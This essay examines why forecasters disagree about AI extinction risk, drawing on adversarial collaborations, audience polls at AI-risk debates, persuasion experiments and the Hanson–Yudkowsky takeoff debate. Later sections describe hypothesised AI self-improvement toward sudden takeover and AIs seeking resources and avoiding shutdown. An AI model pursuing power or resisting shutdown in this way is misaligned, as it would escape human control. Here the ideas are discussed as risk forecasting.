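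Both calculations are valid if their assumptions are right, so checking the arithmetic cannot show which is better. A skeptic may overlook that one failure makes the next much more likely, or that there are other routes to disaster. A concerned participant may count something as essential to survival when people could manage without it. More discussion can expose mistakes like these, but it does not resolve whether to start from survival or from extinction.

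The two sides' answers about cruxes fit this explanation. A theoretical solution to alignment would reassure the concerned group but not change the median skeptic's view. Skeptics cared more about real demonstrations of dangerous behavior, but discussion mostly gave them more theoretical arguments, which they had already said they distrusted.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview, but readers of FRI's summary questioned that. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, in which case it might be special pleading. Another suggested that the group has to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that it never has. Wesley denied that the argument was complicated, saying that people are trying to build something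 that could kill everyone and do not know how to control what it would want. FRI did not test whether its participants reasoned the same way about other subjects.

### Trusting one's own side

The answers about cruxes showed that each group expected to learn more if its own peers changed their minds than if its opponents' peers did. This may be reasonable deference, since nobody can check every argument personally. Gus wrote that his response to alignment researchers revising their forecasts "would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind", so he seems to want the evidence rather than just follow the crowd.

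Group pressure could produce the same answers. A researcher whose colleagues all worry about AI may find it awkward to announce a forecast of 0.1%, and a superforecaster may be as reluctant to announce 20%. Blake complained that the concerned spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". FRI acknowledges that it cannot separate pressure from deference using its data. Forecasts varied too much within each group for members to have been under strong pressure to give the same number. The concerned, for example, began anywhere from 4% to 65%. But members could still have felt a weaker pressure to stay on their group's side of the dispute. Researchers could look for this by comparing the forecasts people give in private with those they give in front of their colleagues.

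The gap would survive discussion if the groups distrusted each other's reasoning. If a skeptic thinks concerned forecasters reason badly, the skeptic learns almost nothing about AI from hearing that they put the risk at 20%. Neither group can easily prove that it deserves more trust, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions and alignment researchers earned theirs through technical work.

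FRI's readers argued about how much concerned participants should learn from their failure to persuade anyone. One reader, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT, thought that if careful people spend many hours on an argument and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably weak. A concerned participant objected that FRI had picked these skeptics for their low forecasts, so their resistance was less informative than a random group's would have been. The superforecaster replied that the skeptics in the XPT had not been picked that way and had not become more worried either. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics took a middle position, arguing that the skeptics could have found holes in their early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points, so it was somewhat informative that they did not.

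### Motive and temperament

The same superforecaster suspected that the concerned had more reason to deceive themselves, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This suspicion is plausible, but it does not show that anyone's forecast was biased. Skeptics may also have something to lose, such as a reputation for keeping calm when others panic. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts during the project and none raised theirs, which would be surprising if they were determined to defend a high number.

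The evidence about personality comes from casual observation. FRI's staff noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, and wondered whether the skeptics were more conscientious. But most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who probably earned their forecasting records partly through diligence, and FRI had given the skeptics extra reading. Even if the skeptics were more conscientious, that would not explain why their forecasts were low. Some early reviewers of FRI's report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience.

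A reader of the summary developed this into a theory about personality. The reader thought the two groups' forecasts up to 2030 were too similar to explain their disagreement about 2100, and so looked for something that stays the same over eight weeks and affects only distant, abstract questions. The reader proposed that people high in openness take strange ideas more seriously, and that people high in neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions, assume the world is dangerous. The theory remains a guess because FRI didn't give anyone a personality test.

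The available forecasts give mixed support to the idea that the gap reflects a general sense of danger. In the XPT, people who gave high probabilities for one threat tended to do so for others, which fits the idea. But in the 2023 survey, the skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned on some questions. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100, compared with 2% among the concerned, and they expected more harm from AI after 2100. The premise that the two groups agree on forecasts up to 2030 is also doubtful, since they disagreed sharply about whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities by then. A better test would measure personality before any discussion and ask the same people about dangers unrelated to AI.

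## Do adversarial collaborations change minds in other fields?

The small changes in FRI's 2023 project are not unusual. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and political science have run joint experiments on the questions that divided them, which FRI's participants could not do, and most still kept their theories. But they often conceded smaller points, and in one recent dispute the two sides' confidence converged after they saw the results.

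### What collaborators report

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted the 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied. Of these, 10 (34%) reported a change in beliefs, 7 (24%) reported no change, and 12 (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

The 34% is hard to interpret because the question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so someone could answer yes if only their opponent had moved. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had shifted about equally or that the opponent had come closer to them. Five people complained that their opponent had moved too little, and nobody said that the results favored the opponent's theory. There were some concessions. For example, one respondent's team discovered that its own choice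 of analysis had partly caused the conflict with the rival model. But another respondent thought that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider".

All 29 respondents had finished their project or nearly finished it. Isch and colleagues knew of one team that had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody from an abandoned project replied. Other teams probably broke up without publishing anything, so a search for papers would miss them. People are most likely to quit if they cannot agree on a test or come to distrust each other, and they probably changed their minds less than those who stayed. The survey therefore probably overstates how often people who start a collaboration change their minds. But if people whose theories did well were keener to reply and had less reason to change their minds, that could bias the results the other way.

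Among the 87 people contacted, the share who would have reported a change could be anywhere from 11% to 78%, depending on how the 58 who did not reply would have answered. The respondents had to rely on memory because nobody had recorded their beliefs beforehand. Clark and Tetlock are also prominent advocates of adversarial collaboration, and one of the 18 projects was their own.

FRI did record forecasts beforehand in its 2023 study, and 15 of the 22 participants deliberately changed theirs. Many of the changes were too small for anyone to call a change of mind, though by the survey's loose standard the participants might look unusually open-minded. Neither set of figures suggests that people who argue about AI are more stubborn than other researchers.

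### Linda again

The experiments on Linda, the fictional bank teller, show how two people can accept the same data and keep different theories. Hertwig and Kahneman made opposite predictions about the phrase "and are", but both expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to eliminate the error, because it clearly describes a subset of bank tellers. In the first experiment, students still gave the subset a higher estimate, an average of 34.6 women out of 100, than other students gave for bank tellers, which was 24.6.

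Nobody had predicted how much the results would depend on whether students judged other occupations at the same time. Kahneman concluded that people who see a single description think about it analytically and notice that it is a subset, while people who compare several descriptions judge each by how well it fits Linda. Hertwig thought the extra items might distort the estimates. When Mellers and colleagues added five such items, the average estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the average for the "and are" description hardly changed. The students in the experiments with and without the extra items came from different universities, which might explain part of the fall.

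Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that in some conditions people do not judge by resemblance. Each could concede this by limiting where his theory applied, without giving it up. Kahneman also proposed a further test. He predicted that people would make the error again, even without the extra items, if something distracted them.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error with Linda and no sign that an ambiguous "and" had caused it, which favors Kahneman in the original dispute. They did not find the error with the study's other character, a college dropout called James, so neither side can assume that the error is universal.

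### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories about how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably towards the back of the brain.

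*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint test of the two theories. Supporters of both worked with neutral researchers to write down predictions and the results that would count as failures. The neutral researchers then collected and analyzed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in some epilepsy patients, with implanted electrodes.

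| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about an image | Mainly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both regions held the type of image, but only the back reliably held the direction it faced |
| Activity while the image is visible | Continuous, at the back | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some continuous activity at the back, and no second burst as predicted |
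| Synchronized activity between regions | Continuous, within the back | Brief, between the prefrontal cortex and areas further back | Neither on the agreed measure, though an exploratory measure fitted the workspace theory |

The missing second burst was the workspace theory's worst failure. People notice when an image disappears, so the theory implies that the prefrontal cortex should respond when one does. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern. Weak measurements probably don't explain this, because the same region responded strongly when images appeared. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of continuous synchronization, but this evidence is weaker because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

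Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the synchronization prediction had failed, but thought the results supported their overall claim about the back of the brain. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They had expected some of this, because an experiment on brain regions cannot directly test the mathematical core of either theory, so a theorist can change the proposed location of consciousness and keep the rest of the theory.

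The project also failed to calm the wider argument. Three months after the team announced its results in June 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who helped organize the letter, told The New York Times (2025) that "I don't get the impression that these challenges have done anything to the theories". Lau has a rival theory and had reviewed the paper unfavorably, so he is hardly neutral. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist not involved in the experiment, admired it but did not expect the theorists to change their minds, and thought the best one could hope for was that other people would.

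The clearest concession came from a bet. In 1998 Christof Koch, who favors integrated information theory, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that neuroscientists would work out how consciousness arises within 25 years. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* reports that Koch conceded in 2023. The bet had a deadline and a question simple enough that both men could see who had won. But Koch was conceding that the problem was still unsolved, which he could do without giving up integrated information theory.

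### Who is more rigid, the left or the right?

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, the two are about equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who had published evidence for each view. The team listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and any member could reject any measure as flawed or biased. The only one nobody rejected was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

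In the experiments, participants rated the accuracy of a political claim from 0 to 100, read that university research supported it, and rated it again. Each claim had a version that suited liberals and one that suited conservatives. For example, some people judged whether the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others whether state economies do better under Republican governors. The team had used an earlier test with about 2,000 people to help choose balanced claims and sources that both sides trusted about equally.

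Across two studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives moved slightly less than liberals towards the evidence (17.7 points against 20.4 in the first study, and 12.8 against 14.7 in the second). People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates. The team agreed on these numbers but expected scholars to disagree about what they mean. Those who believe conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference appeared in both studies, while those who believe the two sides are equal can answer that two or three points on such a scale is close to nothing.

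The researchers had made this disagreement possible by deciding not to set a minimum difference that would count, so a very small effect could support either view. The team did agree that researchers, including themselves, might need to change their beliefs, and should stop asking who is more rigid and ask when politics makes people rigid.

The participants in these experiments changed their views much more than the experts in most adversarial collaborations did. But the participants were rating single claims that they may never have thought about, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

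### A collaboration organized with AI

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a case in which the two sides did move closer. Earlier research had found that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture of a crowd. The two sides disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the minority in the picture is also a minority where the viewer lives.

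Large language models extracted and organized the competing claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers improved these designs and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority share overall, and did so more when the same group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps reported more similar confidence in the key hypotheses.

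The researchers did not run a comparison without the AI, so it is unclear how much it contributed to this. They suggest that an AI can make a collaboration easier to start and seem fairer, which is plausible but untested. The question was also narrow, and the experiments gave a clear answer. Language models could organize the arguments about AI risk in the same way, but they could not supply an experiment that would settle them. AI systems might also seem less impartial to people arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

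### When the deciding evidence lies in 2100

In all these disputes, the opponents could gather new evidence together, which *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists as a main step of an adversarial collaboration. FRI's participants could not do this for the question of whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100.

Some joint experiments take years. Bowes and colleagues collected the data for their two main studies between January and August 2022, but the consciousness project took seven years from planning to publication. Another group began planning tests of three theories of consciousness in 2020 and was still collecting data for one set of experiments in December 2025 (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*). Still, all of these researchers could expect to see their results during their careers.

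Even the outcome in 2100 would settle less than an experiment does. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance and a skeptic gives it 0.12%, the final medians in FRI's study. They therefore give 80% and 99.88% to no catastrophe, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25 in the skeptic's favor, so humanity's survival would be weak evidence that the skeptics had been right. A catastrophe might leave no one alive to change their mind, though it would be strong evidence for the concerned group, with a ratio of about 167.

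Compromise is also harder on AI risk. The moderators whom Isch and colleagues surveyed said that both sides are often partly right, in different conditions. For example, Hertwig and Kahneman could each explain some of the Linda experiments. Extinction by 2100 is a single event, so the two sides cannot agree that it happens in some conditions and not in others. They could still settle on a probability in between, but they have no results to base it on.

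The AI-risk participants had less reason to change their minds than the researchers in other fields, most of whom kept their theories even after seeing new data. The minority salience study suggests that clear data can bring opponents closer, at least on a narrow question, but it does not show that discussion alone would have had the same effect.

Collaborations can still be useful when nobody changes sides. Bowes and colleagues rejected 43 of 44 measures, which showed how many earlier findings about rigidity rested on measures that some experts in the field do not accept. The consciousness theorists had to commit publicly to predictions, so outsiders can see which failed. Supporters of both theories have since planned new tests together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes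 these experiments, which use monkeys and mice.

FRI's questions about events by 2030 are the closest equivalent for AI risk. Robinson and colleagues describe a way to learn more from such questions. In their project, supporters of each theory predict the result of every experiment, including those designed around a rival theory, and say how confident they are. The researchers will judge the theories only after combining all the results, giving more weight to the confident predictions. People who disagree about AI could likewise write down how much they would change their minds if several of their predictions failed, before the answers start to arrive.

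## Do public debates about AI risk move their audiences?

People who know little about AI risk often become more worried after hearing an advocate, at least for a few hours. People who already know the arguments change their views much less. When prominent scientists from both sides debated in Toronto in 2023, the audience's votes shifted slightly toward less worry, but a voting failure makes that shift uncertain. The votes do not show whether the debaters changed their own forecasts.

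### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

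Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies keep developing it with little outside interference. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and the main results cover the 89 whose before and after answers could be matched. Their mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

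| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing or a little | 16 | 10 | 0 | +12 (the 15 who had heard a little) |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise, because careless answers would have gone down about as often as up. News is also an unlikely explanation because the event took about an hour, an advantage over FRI's projects, which lasted for months. But Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as a similar audience listening to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Some people may also have felt that a higher number was expected after such a talk, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody polled the audience again a week or a month later.

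The coarse ranges make the size of the change hard to judge. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as rising by 20 points, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%. The median for the whole group made this jump, which makes the event look more persuasive than the 6.4-point rise in the mean does. But small steps across a boundary can't explain the whole rise in the mean, because at least some of the 29 people who went up must have moved by more than one range to produce it.

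The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates, and most worked outside universities or had retired. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their opening estimate of 50.5% was about three times the mean that AI researchers gave in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If some of them left because the talk did not impress them, the published results exaggerate its effect.

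Soares was both the advocate on stage and an author of the study. Kestin's questions made the conversation two-sided, but Kestin read out objections as a moderator, whereas an opponent would have believed them and could have answered back. The event therefore tested how much one well-prepared advocate can move a receptive audience.

The most interesting result is the difference between newcomers and experts. All the groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. But the organizers asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have produced part of the pattern. Listeners who found the arguments striking might have decided that they had known little about them before, while unimpressed listeners might have felt they already knew them. The fall among self-described experts depends on two people, too few to show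 that experts in general would become less worried.

### The Munk Debate

Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) describes a sold-out debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. LeCun expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually but thought people would keep it under control. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was a long way off and that warnings of an existential threat had little scientific basis.

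Before the Munk Debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organizers' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), records a swing of three percentage points against the motion and names LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed it, as the winners. About 64% of voters still supported the motion. Other figures also circulated, including a gain of 4 points reported in Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*.

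The final vote was unreliable because the voting page failed to load at the end of the evening. The organizers had to collect votes by email afterwards, and many people may not have replied. If 40% of the motion's opponents answered the email but only 35% of its supporters did, support would have fallen from 67% in the first vote to 64% in the second without anyone changing their mind. Commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also suspected that the change was within the margin of error.

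Clickers are a safer way to collect votes. Bryson (2018) recalls in *Outcome of grand debate on AI ethics* that the organizers of a 2018 debate handed them out for anonymous votes before and after, and that nobody could see the outcome until voting had closed. Everyone still in the room could vote at once, and people couldn't follow the majority because they didn't know what it was.

Even a perfect count would say little about how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience had done so, but three points is the difference between the numbers of people who moved in each direction. Many different audiences could have produced the same result:

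| Share of audience that left the "for" side | Share that left the "against" side | Share that changed sides | Final vote for the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 64% |
| 5.9% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 64% |
| 19.5% | 16.5% | 36% | 64% |

In the second row, each team persuades the same proportion of the other's supporters, about 9%. LeCun and Mitchell still win, because their opponents started with twice as many supporters to lose. Scoring a debate by its swing therefore favors the team that starts with less support. This makes for a better contest when one side of the motion is much more popular, but a team can win without being more persuasive.

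Something similar might happen even if the arguments had no effect. One LessWrong commenter guessed that people without strong opinions drift toward an even split when they hear two equally clever teams disagree. If so, the Toronto audience would have shifted because it learned that experts disagree, and it might have moved toward worry if it had started 67% against the motion.

An undecided option complicates the scoring further. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier debate on whether to distrust the promises of AI, in which 30% of the audience began in favor of the motion, 41% against and 29% undecided. Either team could have gained up to 29 percentage points by persuading only undecided audience members.

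Votes on the Toronto motion are also hard to read as forecasts. Tegmark put the probability of catastrophe above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A listener who settled on 5% could reasonably have voted either way. Someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 10% during the debate could have voted for the motion both before and after it.

The Harvard audience became more worried, and the Toronto audience apparently became slightly less worried. The presence of opponents is an obvious explanation, but the events also differed in their questions, voting methods and audiences, and almost three years of AI progress separated them. An organizer could test whether opponents matter by randomly assigning people to hear Soares alone or against an opponent.

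### Experiments with readers

Researchers have run controlled experiments of this kind with written material. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online experiments in 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across groups.

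The headlines about existential risk had a small effect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, about half as large in proportion, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. These ratings are not quite forecasts, because the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. A person could give a high rating to something they thought possible but did not expect. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

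In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks. The 97 people who read it and passed a comprehension test came to see AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to existential risk, whether humans might lose control of AI.

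The change in opinions about society is more convincing than the change in opinions about safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society both times. The questions about safety testing differed before and after and always came in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of what participants had read. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the more than 700 other participants who answered the same questions after reading neutral articles would help show whether the questions caused the change.

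Some before-and-after surveys report much larger effects. *AI X-risk in the News* describes surveys about individual media items, one of which, from The Economist, raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Part of this rise may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted, since people who have just read about a danger can easily guess why they are being asked how concerned they are. The samples can also be unrepresentative. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, a post about related research, warned that participants on the survey site Prolific tend to be liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology and gender.

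Being concerned about AI risk is also different from forecasting it or being willing to act on it. Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed public awareness since December 2022, asks people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts them as aware if they mention AI without prompting. A person can list AI third and still think extinction is almost impossible.

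Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would motivate people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

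This method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could have some effect. It also doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth, but they tested neither explanation. They want to mobilize the public in favor of AI regulation, and for that purpose a message about jobs may be more useful than one that raises someone's estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 5%.

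### From listeners to forecasters

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on informed people. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

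Before and after reading, the respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and the different texts had similar effects. One respondent complained that the assigned reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". FRI's skeptics said something similar about theoretical arguments.

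Experts may still be open to persuasion despite Field's result. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is probably too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. The reading also took less than five minutes. Many of these experts knew little about the subject, since 63% had at most heard of the argument that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and avoid shutdown. Those who knew such ideas better tended to be more worried. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the doubt about AI risk, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it.

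The Harvard data also suggest that an hour of argument does little to change the estimates of people who know the subject. Of the 42 respondents who had heard a great deal about it or called themselves experts, 32 stayed in the same range, seven went up and three went down. Their mean estimate rose by about one point. FRI's skeptics had spent far longer on the subject, so unfamiliarity may explain why many members of the public are not worried about AI, but it may explain very little of the gap between FRI's two groups.

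The Harvard poll would have missed most changes among people like FRI's skeptics anyway. All 11 of them gave forecasts below 5%, the poll's lowest range, throughout the 2023 project. A superforecaster who went from 0.1% to 4% would have multiplied their estimate by 40 and still counted as unchanged. Poll respondents also had to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies, an assumption that FRI's participants disagreed about.

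Listeners at a public event pick a range on a phone and never have to defend it, so they have less reason to be careful than FRI's participants, who had to defend their forecasts to opponents. A large swing in an audience's estimates shows that a speaker was convincing, but not that the estimates became more accurate.

Even if experienced forecasters responded to a talk exactly as the Harvard audience did, the two sides would not move closer together. The rise in that audience's mean estimate, from 50.5% to 56.9%, multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.3. The same factor would move the median skeptic in FRI's project from 0.12% to about 0.16% and the median concerned participant from 20% to about 24%, widening the gap between them by about four percentage points.

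## Do the debaters change their own forecasts?

Prominent debaters have seldom changed their forecasts during a debate. The few clear changes on record came more from checking facts and from AI progress than from anything an opponent said. Ege Erdil, a researcher who long expected slow progress, now has a median date for automating work that is about 23 years earlier than the one he gave in 2023. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in 2023 and 2026, and they still disagree about the next three years.

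Public debaters record their forecasts less consistently than FRI's participants, who answered the same question before and after their project. Debaters reword the question from year to year, mention a number in passing, or describe their expectations without numbers, so in several cases nobody can measure how much they changed their minds, if at all.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

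From June to December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how suddenly AI might take over. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, and so become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could respond. He called this "foom". Hanson expected many teams to make small improvements and copy each other's, so that no single team got far ahead. He also thought computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive before hand-coded AI.

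They disagreed about method too. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky argued that someone who understands the causes of a trend can predict when it will break. Human engineers produced the steady growth in computing power, for example, so engineers who thought a million times faster ought to speed it up. Hanson relied on research into economic growth, which economists had tested on many other cases. He told Yudkowsky there was a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern of growth would not continue. He was fairly unsure of his own method, then, but the pattern could break without one AI taking over the world.

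On November 18, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that the risk was almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on making it friendly. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful "suddenly and without warning". Hanson put the chance at under 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 10%. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky put it at over 70% for the next century. They had been arguing since June, but Hanson had not realized how far apart they were.

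Hanson and Yudkowsky may not have been answering quite the same question. Hanson seems to have assumed that someone had already built a hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky's figure covered everything that might happen by 2108. Compared directly, their numbers are at least 5.4 apart in log odds, about as far apart as the medians of FRI's two groups were at the end of the 2023 project.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave a new numerical forecast in the closing posts that December, but the scenario they were debating became less sudden. Hanson summarized it as an AI growing by more than 20 orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might need some years to reach a critical point, and that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. A slower takeoff is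 easier to believe, so Hanson could have become more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's view without changing his forecast for the original scenario.

Both men knew Aumann's theorem, and Yudkowsky used a coin to explain why they might still fail to agree. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a coin landed heads. You tell someone, and they reply that they now put it at 25%. Your odds are 4 to 1 for heads, and theirs are 3 to 1 for tails. If they took your evidence fully into account, their own evidence must favor tails by 12 to 1, and you should accept their 25%. But perhaps they thought you were overconfident and treated your evidence as only 2 to 1. Then their evidence favors tails by only 6 to 1, and you should only go down to 40%. To settle the difference, you would have to work out which of you judges your reliability better, and Yudkowsky thought that arguments about this end in "psychoanalysis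 and noise".

They debated again in June 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky told the audience it was "really quite embarrassing" that he and Hanson had not agreed by then. He made one small concession. Hanson doubted that a company whose emulated workers ran 10% faster than its rivals' would capture the whole market, and Yudkowsky accepted this "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient". Hanson said there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should work on the problem, but he had already said much the same in 2008.

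The audience's votes shifted slightly toward Hanson, but he took little credit because he thought contrarians usually win such votes. In his own summary, reproduced in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still called it "quite unlikely" that one team's innovation could take an AI from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. Fifteen years of argument and AI progress had not raised his estimate by 2023. He put a similar scenario that year at "much less than one percent", according to *Linkpost*, a forum post that quotes his essay on AI fears.

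Hanson's forecast of when machine intelligence would arrive moved further from Yudkowsky's. In 2008 he thought it would probably arrive within a century. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.

Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning progressed earlier and faster in the 2010s than he had suggested to Hanson. He was responding to events, which gave him more reason to worry. Lists of risk estimates now put his above 95%, but that figure is for catastrophe and his 2008 figure was for a sudden takeoff, so comparing them doesn't show how far his view has moved.

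### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the math olympiad

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a series of long written conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the argument with Paul Christiano as a sequel to the one with Hanson. Christiano was far more worried about AI than Hanson was, but he expected progress to be more continuous than Yudkowsky did. They disagreed even about how abrupt earlier progress had been. In September 2021 Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players.

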